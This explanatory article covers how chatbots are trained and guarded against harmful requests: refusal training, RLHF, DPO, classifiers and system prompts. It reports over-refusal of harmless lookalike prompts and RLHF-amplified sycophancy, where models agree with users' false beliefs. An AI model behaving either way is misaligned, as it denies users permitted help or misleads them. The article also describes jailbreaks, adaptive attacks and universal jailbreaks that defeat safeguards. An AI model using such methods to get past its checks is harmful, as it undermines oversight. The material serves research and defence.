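# Safety fine-tuning and light guardrails in deployed chatbots

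## What turns a pretrained language model into a chatbot that refuses harmful requests?

A chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude is a large language model, a program that takes in text and produces more text, one short piece (a token) at a time. Its output depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Training has two stages. In pretraining, a developer runs the model over an enormous body of text and adjusts the weights so that it gets better at predicting the next token. The result is a base model. In post-training, which covers all later training, the developer adjusts the same weights further until the model behaves like an assistant that answers questions and follows instructions. Safety fine-tuning is the part of post-training that deals with harmful requests, such as those for help with weapons, fraud or malicious software. The company then puts the model online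 with other software, some of which is also meant to stop harmful answers.

### What a base model does with a harmful request

A base model continues a question as if it were the beginning of a document. Given "How can I create a bomb?", it may continue with an answer, a forum argument, or another question, as if the text came from a quiz. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) states that base models do not follow instructions by default and do not refuse harmful requests.

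Base models sometimes refuse harmful requests even without safety fine-tuning. A commenter on *Base LLMs refuse too*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reported that an older base model, Pythia 12B, refused 13% of harmful requests written as a conversation between a user and an assistant. Internet text includes many examples of people politely declining requests, so a base model will sometimes continue a conversation that way, but it doesn't do so consistently. In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026), tiny changes to the opening of the reply moved a base model's rate of harmful responses from 0.2% to 42.4%. Developers can make harmful responses less likely by preparing the pretraining data with safety in mind. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) used this approach to cut the share of unsafe prompts that a base model completed from 44% to 11%, which is still a lot for a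 product that anyone can use.

So refusal has to come from further training, which builds on what the base model has already learned. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* also found that the internal signal that drives refusal in finished chatbots already separates harmful from harmless prompts in their base models. Post-training seems to connect this signal to refusal. Developers have two basic ways to train a model to refuse. In supervised refusal training, the model learns to imitate written examples of safe replies to harmful requests. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), it learns to produce replies that score highly with a second model, which is trained on people's comparisons between answers.

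OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) includes some answers from before and after safety training. Asked how to make a bomb, an early version of GPT-4 gave a general overview of steps, and the later version declined. The early version also refused to tell a user where to find cheap cigarettes, while the later one listed some places to buy them and added a warning about smoking. Safety training therefore also involves removing some refusals. The early version was not a pure base model, since it already introduced itself as "an AI model developed by OpenAI", so these examples show the effect of extra safety training on a model that can already hold a conversation. Plain refusal training teaches a model to sort prompts into safe and unsafe ones. Later methods, such as the safe completions described in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), judge the reply instead.

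### One request on its way through a chatbot

Suppose somebody types the bomb question into a chatbot with a full set of safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report for a family of models released in July 2026, and Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) both describe roughly this kind of system. The details differ between companies, and a small product may have only one or two of these safeguards.

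An input filter checks the message first. This can be a list of forbidden words or a classifier, which is a model that labels text as allowed or not allowed. If the filter blocks the message, the user gets a stock apology and the chatbot never processes the question. Other filters only flag messages for further review. For GPT-5.6, a fast classifier picks out conversations that touch on biological and chemical dangers or cybersecurity, and a slower model then judges whether a reply is dangerous enough to block. A classifier has its own trained weights, and using one does not change the chatbot's weights.

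The software then places the message after the system prompt, which contains the operator's instructions. Slack, the workplace messaging service, writes explicit safety instructions into the prompts behind its AI features. Anthropic can also add instructions in the middle of a conversation, for example when a classifier detects that a user may be trying to produce spam or malware. These instructions don't change the model's weights, and they can't block anything by themselves. They work only to the extent that the model follows them, which it learned to do in post-training.

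Next the model writes its reply, and a well-trained model declines harmful requests at this stage. This is the only stage that depends on changing the chatbot's own weights for safety. How reliably models refuse varies considerably, even within one company. OpenAI tested two of its models with cybersecurity jailbreaks, which are prompts written to extract an answer that a model has been trained or instructed to withhold. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of these requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%.

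If the model starts to comply, an output filter can still catch the reply, in some systems while the model is writing it. The two larger GPT-5.6 models run with classifiers that monitor the model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes to produce each token. When a classifier detects a suspicious pattern, the system pauses the text being sent to the user, and a separate check decides whether to block the answer or let it continue. These classifiers read the activations without changing the model, so they too are safeguards outside the weights.

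Account review comes last, too late to change the answer. OpenAI sends accounts that pass certain risk thresholds to deeper automated review and sometimes to human reviewers, and it may then restrict, suspend or ban them. This step does not change the model's weights either, but what reviewers learn can lead to later changes in the system. Anthropic's safeguards team describes fixing problems found in its checks by changing either the reward models that steer training or the system prompt. Changing the prompt is faster. Before the release of Mythos 5 and Fable 5, tests showed that responses to users who talked about suicide and self-harm had become worse in some respects, and Anthropic largely dealt with this by updating the system prompt of its claude.ai site.

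Together, these stages make an attack harder. *SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a survey of safeguards around language models, defines a jailbreak as successful only if both the filter returns "allow" and the model produces a reply that a judge labels harmful.

### Where a safeguard sits and how much work went into it

The safeguards that the bomb question passes through are either in the model's weights or outside them. Both kinds can take a little effort or a lot.

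| | In the weights | Outside the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Light effort | A few hundred refusal examples in the training data | A keyword list |
| Heavy effort | A long RLHF campaign with expert testers | A classifier that people attacked for thousands of hours |

*Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (2023) showed that mixing 500 to 1,000 safety examples into 20,000 ordinary training examples was enough to reduce harmful answers substantially without a measurable loss of ability, although adding more safety examples made the models refuse harmless questions. OpenAI's safety training for GPT-4 was more extensive. More than 50 outside experts in fields such as cybersecurity and biological risk attacked the model, and OpenAI used some of their findings to create new training data. It also added safety prompts to the RLHF stage and had GPT-4 grade replies against written rubrics. The finished model responded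 to requests for disallowed content 82% less often than GPT-3.5.

Some guardrails sit outside the model's weights. A simple one is a keyword list, which takes an afternoon to write but will block a pupil's question about the bombing of Dresden and miss a request for bomb-making instructions that avoids the word "bomb". *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a far more elaborate guardrail that uses classifiers. The team at Anthropic invited 405 people to break a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that works on nearly all questions in a dangerous field. After an estimated 3,000 hours or more, nobody had found one that drew out as much detail as an unguarded model gives, but the prototype refused far too many requests. In automated tests of a later, more usable version, the guarded system refused over 95% of jailbreak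 attempts, against 14% without the classifiers. Refusals in ordinary traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points, and the computation needed to run the model rose by 23.7%.

Comparisons of training with filters easily confuse where a safeguard is applied with how much work went into it. If GPT-4's post-training beats a keyword list, the result is very weak evidence about filters, because dozens of experts worked on the post-training while the list took an afternoon.

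People use "light guardrails" for both a thin layer of safety training and a few filters around a model. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) uses "safety guardrails" for refusals that models learned in training. Wang and colleagues use the word only for external checks, excluding safety prompts, whereas Slack includes its prompt instructions. Here, a guardrail is any safeguard that acts on a deployed model without changing its weights, including safety instructions. A light guardrail is one that is quick and easy to add, such as a short safety instruction, a keyword list, or a small general-purpose filter. Training on a few hundred examples changes the weights, so it counts as light safety fine-tuning rather than a guardrail.

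### Measuring a safeguard

Researchers mostly judge safeguards by two numbers. The attack success rate is the share of attack attempts that obtain a harmful answer. The over-refusal rate is the share of harmless requests that are refused or blocked. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives a typical example of a harmless request, "How to kill a python process". This is a programmer's question about stopping a program, but a crude safeguard can misclassify it as violent.

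Take ten requests, five of them attempts to get something harmful and five of them harmless, and put them to four imaginary chatbots.

| Chatbot | Harmful requests answered | Harmless requests refused | Attack success rate | Over-refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses everything | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0% | 100% |
| Answers everything | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 100% | 0% |
| Makes one mistake of each kind | 1 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 20% | 20% |
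| Gets everything backwards | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 100% | 100% |

A chatbot that refuses every request gets the best possible score on attack success, but nobody would use it. Total refusals are also a poor measure because they don't show whether the chatbot refused the right requests. Given five harmful and five harmless requests, a chatbot that wrongly answers one harmful request and wrongly refuses one harmless request makes five refusals, the same number as a chatbot that answers every harmful request and refuses every harmless one.

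Real models come close to these caricatures. Al Hasan and Biswas tested 21 models with openly available weights and found almost no correlation (−0.03) between how often a model refused harmless prompts and how often it complied with harmful ones. The Indian model Airavata-7B refused 40.70% of harmless prompts but still complied with 11.70% of harmful ones. DeepSeek-R1-7B refused only 0.26% of harmless prompts and complied with 29.71% of harmful ones, while Qwen-2.5-7B stayed below 1% on both measures. The replies were labelled by another model, whose labels differed noticeably from a second model's on which replies were harmful, so the exact compliance figures are less reliable than the refusal figures.

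Developers now tend to publish both how often a model refuses harmless requests and how often it gives unsafe replies. In OpenAI's tests on biology, the share of harmless requests that the model refused fell from 30.4% for GPT-5.4 to 1.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol, while unsafe replies to the most severe requests rose from 3.9% to 5.7%. Either number alone would be misleading. The balance between the two errors is partly the developer's choice. For Fable 5.1, a model with stronger hacking abilities than its predecessor, Anthropic knowingly left its classifiers strict enough to block some harmless uses.

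An attack success rate also depends on who is attacking. Many tests use a fixed list of known jailbreaks, whereas an adaptive attacker adjusts to the particular defence, watching what fails and trying again. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested adaptive attacks on 12 published defences against jailbreaks and related attacks. Most of these defences had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. A low score on a fixed list therefore shows that a defence copes with that list, and perhaps little else.

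An attacker's persistence also affects whether a model's safeguards hold. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports one test with a fixed set of prompts and another in which attackers respond to the model's answers over several turns. When attackers get n attempts in the second test, the model passes only if all n fail. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker with 100 attempts would have about a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of succeeding at least once. For filters, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) accounts for attackers' effort differently, by counting the serious weaknesses that testers find per thousand queries.

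The two kinds of test can give very different results, as they did for GPT-5.6. The strongest universal jailbreak found by OpenAI's automated search succeeded 10% of the time at first and 0% after repairs. But the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found new universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity tasks in every round of its testing, often within hours. Its testers could see the safety monitor's reasoning, which a real attacker could not. OpenAI worked to block each jailbreak they reported, but the institute expects further testing to find similar ones.

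## How do supervised refusal training and RLHF change the model?

Supervised refusal training and RLHF both start with a model that can already write refusals and make it more likely to refuse harmful requests. They differ in how they change the weights, the resources they need, and the mistakes they tend to produce.

### Learning from written refusals

The developer begins with a dataset of prompts and replies. Most of the pairs are ordinary, such as a request for a recipe and the recipe, and they keep the model answering ordinary requests. The rest pair harmful requests with refusals. For *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, a team at Huawei mixed 20,000 ordinary pairs with 1,000 harmful prompts, and GPT-4o wrote the refusals.

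Training then uses the same next-token prediction as pretraining. For each pair, the training program computes the cross-entropy loss:

loss = − Σ log π(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

Here x is the prompt, yₜ is the token at position t of the written reply, and π is the probability the model assigns to that token given the prompt and the earlier tokens. Suppose a written refusal begins with "I" and the model assigns "I" a probability of 0.1. That token adds −ln 0.1, or about 2.3, to the loss. If the probability were 0.9, it would add only about 0.1. Developers often compute the loss only on the reply's tokens. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023), a report on Meta's chat models, describes setting the loss on the prompt to zero, so that the model learned to answer such prompts rather than to write them.

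The program next computes the gradient, which shows how to change each weight to reduce the loss. At each position in the reply, the update raises the score of the written token and lowers the score of every other token in proportion to that token's current probability. If the model was very likely to open with "Sure", that token gets most of the decrease. Once the model assigns the refusal a high probability, the example has almost no further effect. The loss measures only how well the model predicts the written reply and includes no measure of harm, so a clumsy refusal trains the model as strongly as a careful one.

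A model uses the same weights for every prompt, so training on one prompt also changes its replies to others. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* approximates this effect by assuming that when the model trains on a reply to one prompt, the probability of the same reply to another prompt changes in proportion to how similar the two prompts are. Two prompts count as similar if training on them would change the weights in similar directions. Refusal training depends on this effect because 1,000 examples cannot cover every harmful request. After training, two of the three models in the experiment refused more than 90% of harmful prompts, and the smallest refused about 75%.

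Refusal also spreads to harmless prompts that look harmful. One test prompt was "What steps should I take to eliminate jobs at my company?" The models refused more than 20% of such lookalikes. In the smallest model, even a question about how hurricanes form had a refusal probability of around 10% partway through training. The measured similarity between harmful prompts and their lookalikes stayed high throughout training, so longer training of the same kind did not help the models tell them apart. Adding an earlier training stage that pushed the two groups apart inside the model reduced refusals of lookalikes and kept the models about as safe, which supports the idea that this similarity causes the mistaken refusals.

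### Learning from comparisons

RLHF usually starts from a model that has had some supervised training. The model writes two or more replies to the same prompt, and a person picks the better one. Choosing takes less effort than writing, and people can judge replies they could not have written.

These choices train the reward model. It is often a copy of the language model with a new final layer, which outputs a single number, r(x, y), for a prompt x and a reply y. For each comparison, the loss is:

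loss = − log σ(r(x, preferred) − r(x, rejected))

The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns the difference between the two scores into a probability. This follows the Bradley–Terry model, an older statistical model of choice in which the chance that somebody prefers one item to another depends only on the difference between the items' scores. If the reward model gives both replies the same score, it predicts a 50% chance for each and the loss is 0.69. If it scores the preferred reply three points higher, it predicts a 95% chance of that choice and the loss falls to 0.05. If it scores the preferred reply three points lower, the loss is 3.05, and the update pushes the two scores strongly in the other direction.

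The loss in this formula depends only on the differences between scores. Adding ten points to every reply's score would leave the loss unchanged, so a score of zero has no natural meaning such as "safe". The reward model learns which reply people prefer, but whether either reply is acceptable has to be decided separately.

In the last stage, the chatbot model writes replies to fresh prompts and the reward model scores them. A reinforcement learning algorithm, often proximal policy optimisation (PPO), then changes the chatbot's weights to make high-scoring replies more likely. Pursuing the score alone would ruin the model. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that the best strategy would then be to put all probability on the single top-scoring reply, even if the reward model were perfect. Real reward models are also unreliable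 on text that looks nothing like the replies people compared. The usual objective therefore includes a penalty for moving away from the starting model:

maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_start)

The first term is the expected reward of the model's replies. The second contains the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the trained model π has moved from the starting model π_start. It is the average of the logarithm of π(y | x)/π_start(y | x) over the replies that the trained model writes, and it is zero when the two models behave identically. The number β sets how strongly the objective penalizes this divergence, so a smaller β allows a larger change.

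### Why the objective reweights replies

This objective has an exact solution, which Korbak and colleagues interpret as updating a prior belief (the starting model) on evidence (the reward):

π*(y | x) = π_start(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Training to the optimum would multiply each reply's starting probability by exp(reward/β). Dividing by Z(x) only makes the probabilities add up to one again.

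Suppose that the starting model refuses a certain harmful request with probability 0.1 and complies with probability 0.9. The reward model gives a refusal 2 points and compliance −1. At β = 1, the refusal's weight becomes 0.1 × e² ≈ 0.739 and the weight of compliance becomes 0.9 × e⁻¹ ≈ 0.331. Dividing each by their sum, 1.070, gives a refusal probability of about 0.69. Other values of β give very different results:

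| β | Probability of refusing | Probability of complying |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.31 |
| 0.5 | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| 0.25 | 0.99994 | 0.00006 |

At β = 1, the optimal model still complies almost a third of the time, even though refusing earns more reward, because of the KL penalty. A model that always refused would earn a reward of 2, but its KL divergence from the starting model would be ln 10, or about 2.3, for a total of −0.3. The optimal model, which refuses with probability 0.69 and complies with probability 0.31, scores about 0.07.

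Compliance becomes rarer down the table but never reaches zero, because every reply that the starting model could write keeps some probability as long as β is above zero and the rewards are finite. At β = 0.5, someone who drew 100 independent replies to this request would have about an 89% chance of getting at least one that complied. The calculation holds for this prompt only. A different wording can have other starting probabilities and rewards, so the formula does not guarantee that the model will refuse that wording too.

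Deleting forbidden replies entirely would mean setting their probability to zero. Korbak and colleagues note that a system can approximate this without any training by discarding unacceptable replies and generating new ones. An output filter that never made a mistake would do this.

Reweighting also cannot create a reply that the starting model would never write. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, illustrate this with a simulated model that chooses among 16 possible answers to each of 512 prompts. Traits associated with high reward become more common, but a trait that none of the answers shows cannot rise or fall. In the example above, if the starting model refused only once in 10,000 attempts, the optimum at β = 1 would raise refusal to only 0.2%. Training would also rarely sample a refusal to reward. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training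 of Language Models* (2026) investigates this dependence on the starting model by giving models different starting probabilities of producing an exact string. This dependence is a good reason to do supervised training first, because a modest number of written refusals can make refusals common enough for reinforcement learning to reward.

Training runs only approach the optimum that the formula describes. Touvron and colleagues set β to 0.01 for their smaller models and 0.005 for the larger ones, after rescaling the rewards. At such low values, the optimum would put nearly all probability on the top-scoring replies. But they trained for only 200 to 400 steps and used held-out prompts to decide when to stop, so stopping early probably limited how much the model changed more than the penalty did.

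Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, used the same formula to remove the separate reward model. If the trained model is optimal for some reward, one can work backwards from the model to the reward: r(x, y) = β log[π(y | x)/π_start(y | x)] + β log Z(x). The last term is the same for both replies to a prompt, so it cancels when they are compared. Substituting the rest into the reward-model loss gives a loss for the chatbot itself:

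loss = − log σ(β log[π(preferred)/π_start(preferred)] − β log[π(rejected)/π_start(rejected)])

Each update in direct preference optimisation (DPO) makes the preferred reply more likely relative to the rejected one, with the most weight on pairs that the model currently ranks the wrong way round. DPO is simpler than PPO and needs less compute because the model does not have to generate new replies during training, but this also means that it learns only from the replies already in the training data. In tests on models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO did at least as well as PPO at controlling sentiment, summarising and holding a conversation.

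### What changes inside the model

Studies of models' internals mostly fit this picture of reweighting. In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) used DPO to make four language models less abusive. An automatic toxicity score for Mistral-7B fell from 0.507 to 0.191, yet the weight vectors they compared before and after training had a cosine similarity of 0.99, where 1 means identical directions. Turning down a few "toxic neurons", which an earlier explanation held to be DPO's main mechanism, accounted for only 2.5% to 24% of the effect, depending on the model. The rest came from small shifts across the whole network. About half of these shifts pushed towards toxicity, but their total effect was smaller than that of the shifts away from it.

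Reinforcement learning on other tasks gives a similar result. According to *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), the internal changes were small and gradual, and concentrated in formatting features in the model's late layers. Adjusting these features without training the model recovered around 80% of the improvement from training.

Refusal training can change a model's internal features a fair amount even when its raw activations barely change. In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, Chopra (2026) trained a small Gemma model on 2,000 examples of refusing harmful requests. The raw activations before and after training had a cosine similarity of at least 0.98. But when Chopra used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits activations into many more specific features, the similarity in a late layer was only about 0.71. The model had already been through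 instruction training, so the result applies better to additional safety training than to turning a base model into an assistant.

Behaviour is more direct evidence that old abilities survive, and one of the first large RLHF projects already supplied some.

### InstructGPT: following instructions came first

In 2022 OpenAI used RLHF to turn GPT-3, a base model, into a set of models called InstructGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the process. About 40 contractors wrote replies to about 13,000 prompts for a supervised dataset. For another 33,000 prompts, they ranked between four and nine of the model's replies; a ranking of nine yields 36 pairwise comparisons. OpenAI used a third set of 31,000 prompts, with no human labels, for the reinforcement learning.

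The contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model's replies to those of GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons. They even preferred the replies of a version with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3, which has 175 billion. Contractors who had not produced any training data had similar preferences, so the models had learned more than the tastes of the small team that produced it.

The gains in safety were much smaller. Whether RLHF makes a model safer depends on what the raters reward, and during training OpenAI told the contractors to put helpfulness to the user first, even when a request might be harmful. It left refusals to later work. When told to be respectful, InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3, but this advantage disappeared without the instruction. When told to be toxic, InstructGPT was considerably more toxic than GPT-3 because it had become better at following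 instructions. RLHF had not removed the model's ability to write abuse, and had made that ability easier to elicit.

### Llama 2: a separate reward for safety

Meta explicitly aimed for safety at every stage of post-training for Llama 2-Chat, released in 2023. Annotators wrote prompts that they thought might provoke an unsafe reply, then wrote safe answers to them. Under Meta's guidelines, they were to do more than refuse. A good answer would address any immediate danger, explain the risks and, if possible, offer other useful information. Touvron and colleagues report that the model learned this quickly and soon wrote more detailed safe answers than the average annotator. After collecting a few thousand examples, Meta switched to collecting comparisons between model answers.

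For the safety comparisons, annotators wrote provocative prompts and chose the safest of several replies. In 18% of the resulting pairs only the chosen reply was safe, in 47% both were safe, and in 35% both were unsafe. Meta trained separate reward models for safety and helpfulness, since a detailed answer to a question about bombs can score high on helpfulness and very low on safety. Reinforcement learning used the safety score if the prompt carried a risk label or the safety score fell below 0.15, and the helpfulness score otherwise. On Meta's test set, 89% of the replies flagged by this threshold were unsafe, but it caught only 55% of the unsafe replies.

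Meta also used context distillation, which trains the effect of a safety instruction into the model's weights. Meta added an instruction to be safe and responsible to risky prompts, collected the model's answers, and then trained the model on those answers with the instruction removed from the prompts. This sometimes made good answers vague, so Meta kept a new answer only when the safety reward model scored it above the old one.

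More than 350 people, including specialists in fields such as cybersecurity and election fraud, attacked successive versions of the models over several months, and the developers used their findings in further training. For the smallest model, the number of prompts that produced a violation fell from 1.8 to 0.45 per person per hour.

An early supervised version of Llama 2-Chat wrote a scam email on request, and the final version refused. In a human evaluation with about 2,000 adversarial prompts, the 34-billion-parameter version of Llama 2-Chat broke the safety guidelines on 4.45% of them. Falcon, another openly available model, did slightly better at 3.88%, largely because its replies were short, and raters found them less helpful. Meta wrote the guidelines for this test, which may have favoured its own models. False refusals occurred on about 0.05% of ordinary prompts but were much more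 common on 210 harmless prompts containing alarming words, such as a request for a "Christmas Crack" recipe.

### Imitation and reinforcement compared

Supervised training shows the model only good replies. As a side effect, it makes the alternatives at each position in those replies less likely, but it never scores what the model would have written after a different opening. This may be one reason refusals can be fragile, as a later section explains.

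Reinforcement learning trains the model on its own replies. In the worked example, the starting model earns an average reward of −0.7 (0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × −1). A refusal scores 2.7 points above this average and compliance scores 0.3 points below it, so a simple algorithm makes refusals more likely and compliance less likely. The model therefore gets direct feedback on the harmful replies it tends to write, including any that annotators didn't think of.

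Some methods called RLHF still train the model by imitation. Meta used only rejection sampling for its first four rounds of RLHF and added PPO after that. In rejection sampling, the model writes several replies and is then trained on the one with the highest score, so it learns to imitate its own best replies.

Touvron and colleagues came to favour comparisons between answers over written examples. Their annotators wrote answers of uneven quality, and the supervised model learned to imitate the poor ones as well as the good. Comparisons helped to weed out the worst answers and could reward replies that were better than any annotator would have written. This was a development team's experience, not a controlled experiment, and the RLHF versions used far more data and labour than the supervised ones, so we can't tell how much of their better results came from the method itself.

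The two projects give an idea of the costs. Their figures cover post-training as a whole, of which safety was only a part.

| | Supervised training | RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| What people supply | Written replies | Choices between replies |
| Data for InstructGPT | About 13,000 prompts with replies | 33,000 prompts with rankings, plus 31,000 unlabelled prompts |
| Data for Llama 2-Chat | 27,540 written examples | About 1.4 million comparisons by Meta's annotators |
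| Computation for the largest InstructGPT model | 4.9 petaflop/s-days | 60 petaflop/s-days |

Pretraining GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days of computation. One petaflop/s-day is the amount a machine performs in a day at 10¹⁵ operations per second. Both stages of post-training together took less than 2% as much. RLHF is still the more awkward method to run because, as Rafailov and colleagues note, it involves training several models and generating text throughout the process.

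The human work in RLHF takes longer than the computation. One PPO step on Meta's largest model took about 330 seconds, so a run of 200 to 400 steps would take between 18 and 37 hours. The whole project took several months because annotators delivered comparisons in weekly batches and Meta trained five successive RLHF versions. Meta held back the 34-billion-parameter model because it had not had time to test it enough. Supervised refusal training can be much quicker, especially when another model writes the refusals, as GPT-4o did for the Huawei team.

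### How reward models go wrong

A reward model learns to predict which replies raters choose, but people choose replies for many reasons and don't always agree. Ouyang and colleagues found that their contractors agreed about 73% of the time. Meta's safety reward model matched annotators' choices on 94% of the pairs in which they had rated one reply significantly better, but on only 55% of those with a negligible difference, close to the 50% expected by chance. Training with such a model can teach a chatbot to avoid flagrant violations, but it helps much less with borderline cases.

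Raters' instructions can have unwanted effects too. OpenAI told its contract raters to reward humility about what can be known. When asked what happens when a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT replied that there was no way to predict it accurately. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that the raters favoured hedged answers and that the reward model learned to score such answers highly.

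A more serious problem is that RLHF can reward the model for pleasing people. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) cites earlier evidence that people tend to prefer replies that match a user's views, and argues that changes in the raters' state can also bias their choices. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) analyse how training affects sycophancy, which here means agreeing with a user's false belief. If sycophantic replies score higher on average than corrections, training that mildly favours high-reward replies makes the model more sycophantic. With stronger optimisation, a few sycophantic replies with extremely high scores can have the same effect.

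RLHF can increase sycophancy through the same reweighting that produces refusals. Suppose a model agrees with a false belief half the time, and the raters' bias adds one point to the reward for agreeing. At β = 0.5, the optimal model agrees 88% of the time. The effect is largest when the starting model is about as likely to agree as to disagree, and it almost vanishes when the model already gives the right answer nearly every time. Shapira and colleagues found that such reward gaps were common and changed the models' behaviour in every configuration they tested. They propose subtracting a penalty for agreement from the reward, just large enough to keep sycophancy from rising above its level in the starting model.

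Training can teach a model to follow users' mistakes even when the reward is accurate. Soubki and colleagues trained a very small model, with half a billion parameters, on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each question included a hint from the user, and the reward depended only on whether the answer was correct. When at least half the training hints were right, the model followed almost every wrong hint in a later test. Following hints had often produced the correct answer, so training reinforced it. A larger model that could do the arithmetic reliably might well rely less on hints, but the mechanism does not require biased raters.

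Reward models for safety can mistake harmless replies for harmful ones. Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, examined a published "cost model", which scores replies for harmfulness and learns partly from comparisons. When a novelist asked how a character might pick a lock, the cost model gave a reply that suggested calling a locksmith or waiting a score of 0.80 and counted it as unsafe. It also gave 0.70 to a refusal to help somebody extract information from government databases, apparently because the refusal contained the words "dangerous" and "unethical". Training a chatbot on these scores would penalize it for correct refusals.

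Pandit and colleagues trace part of the problem to the comparisons used to train the cost model. Even when both replies are safe, one must be ranked as less safe, and training then raises its harm score. The cost model also trains on labels that mark each reply as safe or unsafe, but the comparisons outnumber them. Five replies to a prompt have five labels and ten possible pairs. The researchers therefore train the cost model on the labels alone. It matched human judgements of safety about 92% of the time on a dataset they built themselves. They still use comparisons to train the part of their system that rewards helpfulness, where it makes sense to ask which of two acceptable replies is better.

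## What do later training methods add to plain refusal?

Models with plain refusal training often refuse harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. They also handle ambiguous requests badly, because neither a full answer nor a flat refusal suits a question that could come from a locksmith or a burglar. Since 2022, developers have tried to fix both problems by training models on written rules and, more recently, by scoring the content of a reply instead of whether the model refused.

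### How harmless wording comes to trigger refusals

Most of the words in a harmful request are harmless. In a request for help with a fake testimonial video, the problem is the word "fake", but supervised refusal training pairs the whole request with a refusal, and the loss doesn't single out that word. The model can therefore learn to associate harmless cues, such as "video", with refusing. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) call these cues "refusal triggers" in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*.

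To test whether a model refuses harmless prompts because they resemble the harmful ones it was trained on, researchers had GPT-4o remove the harmful part of each training prompt. A request for ways to break into a filing cabinet and steal documents became a request for ways to open the cabinet and take the documents out legally. They then trained a version of Llama 3 that other developers had tuned to refuse almost nothing. The model refused 3.6% of the cleaned-up prompts before this training and all of them after training on refusals alone. Even when ordinary examples carried 80% of the weight in the loss, it refused 71%. With looser paraphrases that dropped some of the original details, the figure fell to 45%, as one would expect if resemblance causes the refusals.

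Xue and colleagues then paired cleaned-up prompts like these with helpful answers and added them to the training data. They compared 248 of these matched examples with about 22,000 general ones from Alpaca, a widely used instruction dataset.

| | Before safety training | Refusals plus general examples | Refusals plus matched examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| School maths problems refused | 0% | 95.8% | 1.0% |
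| Hard lookalikes of harmful requests refused | 16.8% | 99.9% | 59.2% |
| Harmful requests not refused (SorryBench test) | 85.7% | 1.4% | 8.0% |

Adding 22,000 ordinary examples did not stop the chatbot from refusing nearly all school maths questions. The matched examples almost did, but they also made the model somewhat more likely to comply with harmful requests. They reduced refusals of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, but the model still refused these far more often than before safety training. The researchers counted refusals by searching for phrases such as "Sorry, I cannot", so the counts don't measure how useful or dangerous the other replies were.

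*Refuse without Refusal* (2026) separates safety-training replies into the statement of refusal and the reasons given for it, and finds that the statement contributes significantly to false refusals. These results explain some over-refusal, but its causes are not fully understood. *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026) points out that existing remedies offer little understanding of why a model with correctly labelled training data still rejects harmless requests.

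### Feedback from written principles

Constitutional AI, which Anthropic published in 2022, replaced much of the human feedback on harmfulness with feedback from a model that follows written principles. In the first stage, the model answers a harmful request, criticises its answer against a principle, and rewrites it. The developer then trains the model on the rewritten answers. In the second stage, a model compares pairs of replies and picks the one that better fits a principle. The developer trains a reward model on these choices, as it would on human comparisons. People still supply the comparisons for helpfulness.

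This saves people from reading and ranking many disturbing replies. It also makes the standard easier to inspect and change, since a developer can edit a sentence and generate new comparisons. With human comparisons, the standard is spread over thousands of individual choices.

OpenAI's rule-based rewards make distinctions that a single preference score can't easily make. They split a safety policy into clauses that a model can check one at a time, such as whether a refusal includes a short apology or lectures the user, and combine the results into a reward. The rubrics in GPT-4's safety training were an early form of this. They distinguished a well-phrased refusal from an evasive one, and the training rewarded the model for answering harmless requests as well as for refusing harmful ones.

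### Reasoning about the policy before answering

With these methods, the rules shape the feedback, but the chatbot doesn't necessarily consult them when it answers. Deliberative alignment, which OpenAI used for its o1 and o3 models, trains reasoning models to consult the rules in the chain of thought they write before their final answer.

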